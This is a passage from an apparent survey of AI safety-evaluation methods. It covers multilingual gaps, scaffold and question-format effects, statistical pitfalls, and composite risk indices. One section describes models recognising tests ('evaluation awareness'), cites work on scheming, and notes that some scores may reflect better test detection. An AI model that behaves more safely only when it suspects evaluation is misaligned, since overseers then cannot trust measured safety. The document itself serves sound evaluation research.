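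Comparing the English score with the overall score understates the gap between English and the other three languages, because English makes up a quarter of the full sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages. The gap is about 0.16, not the reported 0.12. Flash scored higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in English (0.65 against 0.63) but lower in the full sample (0.53 against 0.60).

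An average over models can mislead, just as an average over users can. *RedVox* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, reports unsafe responses in 5.1% of English cases and 10.0% of cases in other languages. Open models account for most of that gap. One of them, Voxtral, reached 28% in Spanish and French, about 15 points above its English rate, while no proprietary model exceeded 3.1% over all languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that 18.7% of responses from ten models in 12 South Asian languages were unsafe, but about half of the unsafe responses came from two models, a Qwen model and a Mistral model.

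Government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada ran a joint test with human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages and five risk categories. Other languages generally scored slightly below English. On privacy, however, the share of acceptable responses in English was below that of the best-scoring language, by about 8 points for one model and about 14 for the other.

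The 8-point gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because picking the best of nine languages exaggerates it. With 148 privacy prompts and a true rate of 80% in every language, luck alone could add about 5 points. The results also come from a single run per language, and both models are well behind current ones.

The mix of cases was a problem here too. The Cantonese test covered only privacy and intellectual property, not jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), where both models did worst. Averaging all the prompts available in each language would therefore have made the Cantonese results look misleadingly good. Vij and colleagues note that languages with partial translations may be missing from their headline figures for this reason.

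Even a complete translation may not test the same thing as the original. Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired in Canada, so complying with a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation was no longer a violation. Using a poem still under copyright there would fix this, but the prompts would then differ in content as well as language.

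Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, separated the effect of language from that of context. They produced 670 prompts about security threats in four versions each: English with American institutions and places, Korean with the same American details, English with Korean details, and Korean with Korean details. They could then isolate each effect by comparing versions that differed only in language or only in these details.

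Lee and colleagues expected Korean details to make models more compliant, but Korean prompts generally drew less harmful output than English ones. Many of the prompts used tricks such as role play, so they also tried direct requests without them. Closed models still produced slightly less harmful output in Korean, but open models produced more. Lee and colleagues suggest that part of the original reduction came from how the prompts were written rather than from better safety training in Korean. A claim that a model is "less safe in Korean" therefore has to specify the kind of request.

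### A Norwegian public-sector comparison

Many languages have no safety benchmark. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) considered a Norwegian public agency choosing between Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, two sets of models it could run on its own computers. They used a tool called SimpleAudit, after checking that it could distinguish safety-trained models from copies with their refusals removed.

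The test has 36 scenarios in four categories: healthcare, language, public sector and safety. An auditor model plays the user and talks to the target system for five turns. A judge model then grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The score is the average grade rescaled to 0–100, and a grade of 0 counts as critical. Gautam and colleagues ran every scenario ten times at four model sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The table gives Borealis minus Gemma in percentage points, so a positive score difference and a negative critical-rate difference both favour Borealis.

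| Size | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, Language | Critical rate, Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4B | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12B | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27B | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis has the higher overall score at every size, though the difference at 1B is within the variation between reruns. In the Language category, the two have similar scores, but Borealis has more critical failures at three of the four sizes. At 27B, Borealis has the better average grade in this category but the worse rate of critical failures.

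Gautam and colleagues conclude that the safer model depends on the category and the risk measure, but the evidence for a real reversal in Language is weak. The published percentages are consistent with a category of eight scenarios run ten times each, so the three higher critical rates amount to 3, 2 and 3 extra failures out of 80 conversations. Reruns repeat the same eight scenarios, so one awkward scenario could account for the whole difference. From these results, an agency has no reason to expect Borealis's overall advantage to extend to Language, but it can't conclude that Gemma is safer there.

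Gautam and colleagues limit their claim to the scenarios, scoring rubric, auditor, judge, sampling configuration and number of reruns they used. They call the case study a sensitivity analysis, not a procurement recommendation, and say that it can't show legal compliance, coverage of every hazard or fitness for deployment. Although the 27B Borealis model came out ahead, it scored only 43.7 out of 100, and 15.3% of its conversations ended in a critical failure.

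In a further experiment, Qwen3.5 9B averaged 79 and Gemma 3 27B averaged 22 on three sets of English scenarios. On the four Norwegian sets, Qwen averaged 42 and Gemma 44. The sets differ in content as well as language, so the loss of Qwen's lead may not be due to language alone. One of the English sets, on which Gemma did especially badly, tests whether a model follows its operator's instructions and has no Norwegian counterpart.

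### Comparing risk categories

Differences in prompt difficulty undermine most claims that a model is weaker on one risk, such as hate speech, than on another, such as crime. Suppose a model fails 30% of hate-speech prompts and 10% of crime prompts. If the hate-speech prompts had been blunter, the same model might have failed only 5% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving someone a novice's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Evaluators have no principled way to calibrate prompt difficulty across risk categories, and often don't try.

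In a joint test in ten languages, Vij and colleagues report that safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest and those against intellectual property violations were generally the strongest. But the jailbreaking prompts came from Meta's dataset of deliberate attacks, while the intellectual property prompts came from a benchmark that mixes risky and harmless requests. The difference in scores could reflect how hard the two datasets are rather than how strong the safeguards are.

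Comparing two models within each category avoids the problem, because both are tested on the same prompts. If model A fails 30% of the hate-speech prompts and 10% of the crime prompts, while model B fails 15% and 20%, A did worse on the hate-speech prompts and better on the crime prompts. Both comparisons hold even if one category is harder than the other.

Comparing categories for a single model makes sense when the cases are a sample of real use. Suppose an evaluator draws harmful requests at random from a deployed system's logs and finds that the system complies with 10% of those about hate speech and 1% of those about crime. The system then complies more often with its users' hate-speech requests than with their crime requests. That doesn't make it inherently more vulnerable to hate speech, since users may phrase those requests more cleverly. The higher rate also doesn't mean more harm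 in total. If users made 100 hate-speech requests and 10,000 crime requests, the system would comply with about 10 of the hate-speech requests and 100 of the crime requests.

### Small slices and false alarms

Splitting test results into subgroups leaves fewer cases in each. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and between 5 and 8 in each of the other languages. Zero unsafe responses in 75 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, but the gap between English and the other languages is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013).

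The order of the other five languages is less certain. Tagalog had the lowest rate (6.7%), and Swahili and Bengali had the highest (10.7%), but the difference is only three responses. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four percentage points would require nearly 800 independent prompts per language. More prompts would not help if the automated classifier that labelled the responses produces more false positives outside English. The paper acknowledges that it did not check for this.

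Testing many slices also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% threshold, a comparison of two equally safe models has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. Over 20 independent slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ten languages and five risk categories make 50 combinations, which would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms. Statistical corrections can make false alarms less likely, but they also make real differences harder to detect.

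The largest gap between two models is the most likely to attract attention, but chance alone can produce a large gap. Suppose two models each have a true failure rate of 10% in every one of 20 slices, with 50 cases per slice. The largest gap between their measured failure rates in any slice will typically be about 12 points. An evaluator who reported only that slice would appear to have found a serious weakness in one model.

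Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which search for possible gaps. They class most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. A gap found this way is a reason to write new cases for that subset and test both models again. If the gap was mostly due to chance, it will usually shrink on the new cases.

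## How prompt format, software and test conditions change the result

A model can get different scores on the same cases when the setting, meaning the conditions under which a test runs, changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how far safety scores depend on the way evaluators collect them. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 90.0% of a set of questions about social groups without bias when it had to pick from listed options, and 99.2% when it answered in its own words.

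### What a setting contains

A setting has at least seven parts:

- Question format. A model may choose between listed answers or write its own, and phrasing matters too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.
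- System prompt. These are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. They can interfere with other parts of the setting. In 10 out of 10 trials with GPT-5.2, a benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped one piece of agent software from working as intended.
- Tools, such as a calculator or a search engine.
- Scaffold. This is software that wraps a model, for example by splitting its task or having a second copy of the model review the answer. Many papers call it a harness.
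- Sampling. The main control is temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks its words. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because providers process requests in batches.
- Reasoning budget and length limit. More reasoning usually improves performance, and a tight limit can cut off an answer before it reaches its conclusion.
- Safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, which the evaluator may leave on or switch off.

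NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that the company running the model can also affect the result. Two providers can serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's because they came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

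### The same setting for all, or the best for each

The choice between one prompt for every system and the best prompt for each, which came up in the NOHARM study, also applies to the rest of the setting, including software and generation settings. A company that wants to swap one model for another and change nothing else needs results from a fixed setting, while one willing to adapt its prompts and software to the model needs results from tuned settings. A result from a prompt that suits a model badly is poor evidence of what that model could do. NAAIMES recommends the same scoring rules in every comparison, but lets prompts and generation settings depend on the purpose.

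The "best" setting for a model depends on the user's goal. A hospital wants the setting in which the model does the least harm, while an attacker wants the one in which it does the most. Models can rank differently under these two criteria, because the model that is safest when carefully configured could still be the most dangerous when an attacker configures it.

Evaluators can't always use the same setting for every model, and doing so can still put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set the temperature, so Gringras could fix it at zero only for the other models. A shared length limit may penalise only the models that write long answers.

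When evaluators tune settings on the same cases they use for the final score, they inflate that score, especially for the model on which they tried the most settings. Choosing the best attack on those cases also inflates the score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using two to five cases for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) used separate cases in this way to compare the two approaches on capability tasks, with ten models and seven scaffolds. It chose one scaffold for all the models and, separately, one for each model, then tested both choices on tasks not used to make them. In all 20 repetitions, the models earned full credit more often overall with individually chosen scaffolds, so sharing one scaffold lowered some models' scores.

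### Six models in four configurations

Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The study used the February 2026 versions of six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. They answered cases from four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 questions about social groups. In some, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the unbiased response is to say so.
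- TruthfulQA, 817 factual questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test, 500 opinion questions in which the user's views or background put pressure on the model to agree.
- XSTest and OR-Bench combined, 500 requests of which the model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest, and a final call receives the original question and combines the workers' answers.

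Of the 62,808 planned responses, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra failure in about every 14 cases.

That average combines changes in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, the TruthfulQA score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, while the score on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the requests it should have refused, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

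### The missing answer options

Gringras traced the loss by recording what each call received. Answer options appeared in the input of 75 of the 150 calls that split a task, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls that followed. Nearly all the worker calls therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

Map-reduce lowered five models' scores by between 5.5 and 30 points, and longer reasoning doesn't explain the loss. When the same models reasoned at length on the same questions with the options in view, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

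In a further test, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt. The table shows how many of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA answers were safe.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
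| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, nearly all of the apparent loss of safety came from a change in the question. The other results are less clear. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 67%, and Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so both that instruction and the options themselves may have helped.

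The 7.3-point fall is therefore a poor forecast for other software that splits tasks. Real requests seldom include answer options that splitting could drop, though they contain other context that a worker might need. The size of the fall also depends on the details of the software. In a small trial on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a common toolkit for AI agents, let its workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

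### Multiple choice against open answers

The missing options led Gringras to test question format directly. Five of the models answered 220 questions in both formats, giving 4,400 responses. Two of the five question sets measure knowledge and served as controls.

| Question set | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
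| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked 5 to 20 points safer on the three safety sets with open answers than with multiple choice. Open answers lowered their scores on MMLU, perhaps because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it. So no single correction can convert scores from one format to the other.

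The size of the gap between formats also depended on the model. On sycophancy, Opus rose from 42.1% in multiple choice to 75.0% with open answers, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. Switching to open answers therefore turned a 15-point lead for GPT-5.2 into a 15-point lead for Opus. However, this reversal comes from 70 questions. On the 500 sycophancy questions in the main study, Opus led GPT-5.2 in multiple choice too, by 49.0% to 42.5%.

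Scoring also differed between the two formats. A program compared multiple-choice answers with a key, while a language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would make open answers look safer even if the models behaved identically. An audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but another model did the auditing. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure, including scoring, and says a blinded human check would be stronger evidence.

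### When a scaffold helps one model and harms another

In the sycophancy results, scaffolds changed some models' scores much more than others', so comparisons between models can depend on the scaffold. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's view. Gemini is absent because the responses collected for it came from the wrong model.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce minus direct |
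|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Map-reduce changed the five models' average by only 0.4 points, but it cut Opus's lead over Llama 4 from 38 points to about 2 and moved Opus from first place to third.

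One possible cause is what the models wrote into their sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions in half of the cases, and Llama 4 did in a quarter. When Opus did so, it resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. Gringras found this pattern in a post hoc analysis, and the cases in which a model mentions politics may simply be harder.

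The instructions inside a scaffold also affect accuracy. In another experiment, Gringras kept a chain of four calls and changed only how insistently it told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most insistent version lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Many of the new errors were overcautious. When the passage did contain the answer, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

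*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four newer models on banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its answers (93.6%), and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only through a search tool (82.1%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no significant change across five scaffolds. With 156 cases per combination of model and scaffold, the evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

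On capability tests, the model usually affects scores more than the scaffold does. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of scores across models is 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found small average differences between scaffolds, but no scaffold led consistently across seven models.

The average effect is also small in Gringras's data, where the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark explains 15.1%. Such averages are little help to someone deploying one model, because gains for some models cancel losses for others. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, for instance, varied by 47.5 points between configurations.

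### Effects that come from the scoring software

An earlier version of Gringras's study detected refusals by searching for keywords. Rescoring with a language-model judge showed that this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. With the judge, the measured rate at which sub-tasks leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%, and an apparent 14.2-point softening in DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the other direction. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces refusals of harmless requests held up.

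Keyword scoring is especially unreliable for comparing scaffolds because it tends to misclassify long step-by-step reasoning as partial compliance. The scaffold makes the model write more, which can change the safety score even if the model is no more or less compliant.

A programming error can have the same effect. In a side experiment, Gringras's software looked for a single capital letter as the answer and picked up the pronoun "I" from wordy responses. This produced a 48-point gap between two agent toolkits. Reading the raw responses revealed the error, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

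The result can also depend on how evaluators treat answers that the software can't read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, ReAct lowered Gemini 3 Pro's safety score by 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out.

### Limits of the study and its proposed scorecard

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. The software may suit Opus in ways that are hard to detect. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Gringras added those questions to the plan late, after finding that the original set tested factual knowledge about AI.

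The study used simple scaffolds without web search or long-term memory, and the developers have since released newer models. The study also did not cover risks such as weapons or deception. It shows that these settings can change a safety score, but a new test is needed to measure how much they change the score of a current agent.

Gringras proposes reporting such tests in a scorecard built around a matrix. Each row is a dimension of safety, such as bias or sycophancy, each column is a deployment configuration, and each cell gives the share of safe responses. A buyer who plans to use a multi-agent scaffold can read that column and ignore the rest. The scorecard has no overall score, partly because the reliability of a composite score in this study could have been anywhere from nil to very good.

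A second part of the scorecard translates each loss into the "number needed to harm", a figure borrowed from medicine:

number needed to harm = 1 / |safe rate with scaffold − safe rate with direct access|.

For Opus on sycophancy under map-reduce, this gives 1 / 0.168, or about 6 cases per extra failure. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the change, so Llama 4's improvement would give a similar number. The figure also applies only to benchmark cases, and a customer-service system that rarely receives such questions would see far fewer extra failures. A "methodology stamp" records whether the evaluators registered their plan, hid the models' identities from the judge and checked the scoring.

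A full matrix takes a lot of testing, since four benchmarks and four configurations make 16 cells per model, and each cell needs enough cases to be informative. Reporting both question formats would double the number of cells. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to such tests, and Gringras argues that the guide should require results in both formats.

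### When a model recognises the test

Even with identical prompts and software, two models may not be working under the same conditions if one of them can tell that it is in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Let q be the share of test cases in which a model recognises the test, r₁ its failure rate in those cases and r₀ its failure rate in the others. Then

measured failure rate = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀.

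Suppose two models both fail 10% of the cases they recognise as tests and 30% of the cases they don't. Model A recognises 10% of the cases as tests and model B recognises 60%. A's measured failure rate is then 28% and B's is 18%, although both would fail equally often with users they took to be real.

The problem can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) says such an increase occurred in training aimed at capabilities, without any training against scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's). OpenAI and Apollo also found that training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made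 models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of that reduction may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

More recent rates vary widely between tests. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn cases, but in only 6% of cases where it acted and received feedback.

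Most of the cases in which a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of its cases with suspicion and 39% of those without. If suspicion caused that whole difference, a version that suspected a test half the time would have a measured rate of 31.5%, 7.5 points below its rate without suspicion. But tasks with obvious hazards may also be the easiest to recognize as tests, so the model might have refused them anyway. In one case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but then went ahead with the task.

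Written reasoning is also an uneven basis for comparing models. In *SayDo*, the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning showed no sign of awareness, and the GPT models returned too little reasoning to support a conclusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit remarks about testing in its experiments, but treats its count as a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

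An alternative is to show models transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three proprietary model families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted.

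This measurement also depends on which questions and real transcripts are used. A fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on GPT-4.1, understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues selected the best questions for each model. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models, and mixing the sources could change which model seemed most aware. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

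Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which explicit statements of this awareness had little effect on the answers of open models. Aranguri and Bloom, by contrast, found that such statements raised the refusal rate of Kimi K2.5 on a safety benchmark. Other researchers have altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model's score.

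Discarding the transcripts that mention a test doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves a different mix of cases for each model and misses cases where the model recognised the test without writing it down. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any explicit test awareness alongside the results and discuss how it might affect them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

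## Combining results into ratings and rankings

Evaluators who vary metrics, subsets and settings can end up with hundreds of results for each model, while a buyer often wants one rating. To produce that rating, evaluators usually normalise the results to a common scale, weight them by how much each should count, aggregate them into a total, and convert the total into a grade such as "B+" or "Good". Each step discards information and requires a judgement about what matters.

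### What each step discards

Normalising results to a common scale discards their original units. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and put every result on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Most results were already shares of acceptable responses, but one privacy test produces a correlation between a model's judgements and people's, which can run from −1 to 1, so it was rescaled. A model whose judgements are uncorrelated with people's therefore gets 0.5, the same as a model that passes half the cases in another test. Treating them as equally good is a value judgement, even though it looks like a conversion of units.

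Choosing equal weights is also a judgement, and its effect depends on how the evaluator groups the tests. Deniz and colleagues sort their tests into nine groups, average the scores within each group and then average the groups. One group contains a single test, of whether a model can handle typos and unusual writing styles, and that test makes up 1/9 of the overall score. Another group contains nine tests of safety alignment, such as declining harmful requests, and each of these makes up 1/81. Readers can't tell from the overall score alone how much either kind of test contributed to it.

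Averaging lets good results make up for bad ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b both score 76.3 out of 100 overall, but Qwen scores 99.5 on resisting jailbreaks and 48.4 on privacy, while gpt-oss scores 87.7 and 72.0. The tie makes sense only if resistance to jailbreaks can compensate for leaked personal data. An evaluator who rejects that trade-off can use the lowest score instead of the average, or set a limit for each risk, as Abbas and colleagues do for failures that can't be given a defensible price.

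Converting scores to grades hides differences within a grade and exaggerates small differences across a grade boundary. Whoever sets the boundaries also decides what score is good enough. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen grades from F− to A+. In its results, scores of 67.5 and 73.3 both earn a B, but 73.5 earns a B+.

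### The Systemic Risk Index

Those grades belong to the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard released in September 2026 for people outside AI research. It tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and groups the results into four risk categories from the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues linked each benchmark to a specific harm and each harm to a category, and they acknowledge that experts could reasonably disagree with this mapping.

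Every model is given each item in three forms. The first is the original, which doesn't count towards the score because a developer may have trained on it. The second is a set of four variations: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a reframing (for example, as a question about how one would do something), and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer. For the third, a separate language model, Hermes 4 70B, places the request in a simulated workplace with a system prompt, documents and a conversation history. Fixed rules score the multiple-choice answers, and two language models grade the open ones.

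Users can switch the dashboard between an average and a worst-case score. The average gives the simulated scenarios as much weight as the four variations together. The worst-case score takes each item's lowest result in any variation or scenario, then averages these results across items. Switching from average to worst case lowers the models' scores by 14.8 to 36.6 points. The table shows six of the 18 models.

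| Model | Variations | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Llama and Gemma tie on the average but are more than 14 points apart in the worst case. Gemma's failures are concentrated in the scenarios. Llama does about equally well in both columns but must fail different items in different conditions, so more of its items have at least one bad result. That could mean that small changes in wording defeat its safety training, or only that a small, old model answers erratically. A worst-case score falls as conditions are added, so 35.8 doesn't describe an ordinary user's experience. But all 18 models faced the same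 conditions, so their worst-case scores are comparable.

The overall score is a plain average of the four categories, so some benchmarks count far more than others. A quarter of the total comes from the only loss-of-control benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about matters such as whether the model wants power or survival. Harmful manipulation has eleven scored benchmarks, each worth about 2%. In the worst-case results by company, xAI leads the Chinese developer Z.ai 59.6 to 59.3. If all 17 scored benchmarks counted equally, Z.ai would lead 53.1 to 50.6.

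Emmerson and colleagues also show three benchmarks that they leave out of the score. One measures whether models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic's models score best overall but worst on this benchmark (54.6), while Mistral's score worst overall but best on it (98.8). The exclusion is reasonable for an index of systemic risk, but a security firm choosing a model would want to count refusals to answer legitimate questions. Deniz and colleagues do count refusals of harmless requests, as one of their nine groups.

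To validate the grading, Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade about 95 responses. The judge models agreed with them at a kappa of 0.78 and 0.79, close to the 0.82 between the two people. Agreement was lower on manipulation, at 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the two people. Only five of the responses were from the loss of control category.

In another check, a human rater compared 96 changed items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only four of the eight paraphrases and four of the eight changes between formal and casual language did, though these are small samples. Faulty rewrites matter more in the worst-case view, where a single one can determine an item's score.

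In a survey, 21 volunteers explored the dashboard and rated their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. The survey did not test their understanding, so the true numbers could be lower. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score can't establish that an organisation is safe.

### Whether capability belongs in a safety score

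The dashboard has a slider that lets users count a model's capability against it. The adjusted score is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests, and w is the weight that the user chooses. At w = 0 only safety counts, and at w = 1 only lack of capability does.

Suppose model A has s = 80 and c = 60, while the weaker model B has s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0, A leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, A scores √(80 × 40) = 56.6 and B scores √(60 × 80) = 69.3. The two are equal when

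(80/60)^(1−w) = (80/40)^w, which gives w = ln(4/3) / [ln(4/3) + ln 2] ≈ 0.29.

A looks safer below 0.29, and B looks safer above it. This crossing point depends partly on the capability scale, which has no natural units. If a revised index halved both models' capability scores, to 30 and 10, the order would flip at about 0.53 instead, although neither model had changed.

The argument for including capability is that a failure can do more damage when the model is competent. Some tests measure only whether a model agrees to help with a crime, but a weak model that agrees may produce nothing usable. Emmerson and colleagues included the slider to make clear that risk depends on capability as well as behaviour.

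Their formula is a questionable way to express that argument. If harm requires both a failure and the capability to make it matter, a natural measure is the failure rate multiplied by capability. A model that never fails would pose no risk, however capable it was. But under their formula with w = 0.5, a model with s = 100 and c = 60 scores only 63.2, which is worse than model B's score, even though model B's safety score is only 60.

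The penalty on perfect behaviour is defensible because tests miss failures and attackers sometimes defeat safety training. Capability then indicates how bad an undetected failure could be. But skill at the specific harm matters more here than general intelligence, so an improvement in translation or arithmetic shouldn't make a model look much more dangerous. Publishing separate numbers for behaviour and dangerous capability would let a developer see whether to fix the model's behaviour or restrict access to it.

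### How far a ranking depends on the weights

Deniz and colleagues tested how much their ranking depends on weighting all nine groups of tests equally. They created five other sets of weights for particular uses, such as a healthcare set that emphasises factual accuracy, privacy and safety. They used each set to rank the 15 models that scored best under equal weights.

| Weights | First place | Second place | GPT-4o's rank |
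|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | GPT-5 mini (81.8) | Gemini 3 Flash (80.6) | 7 |
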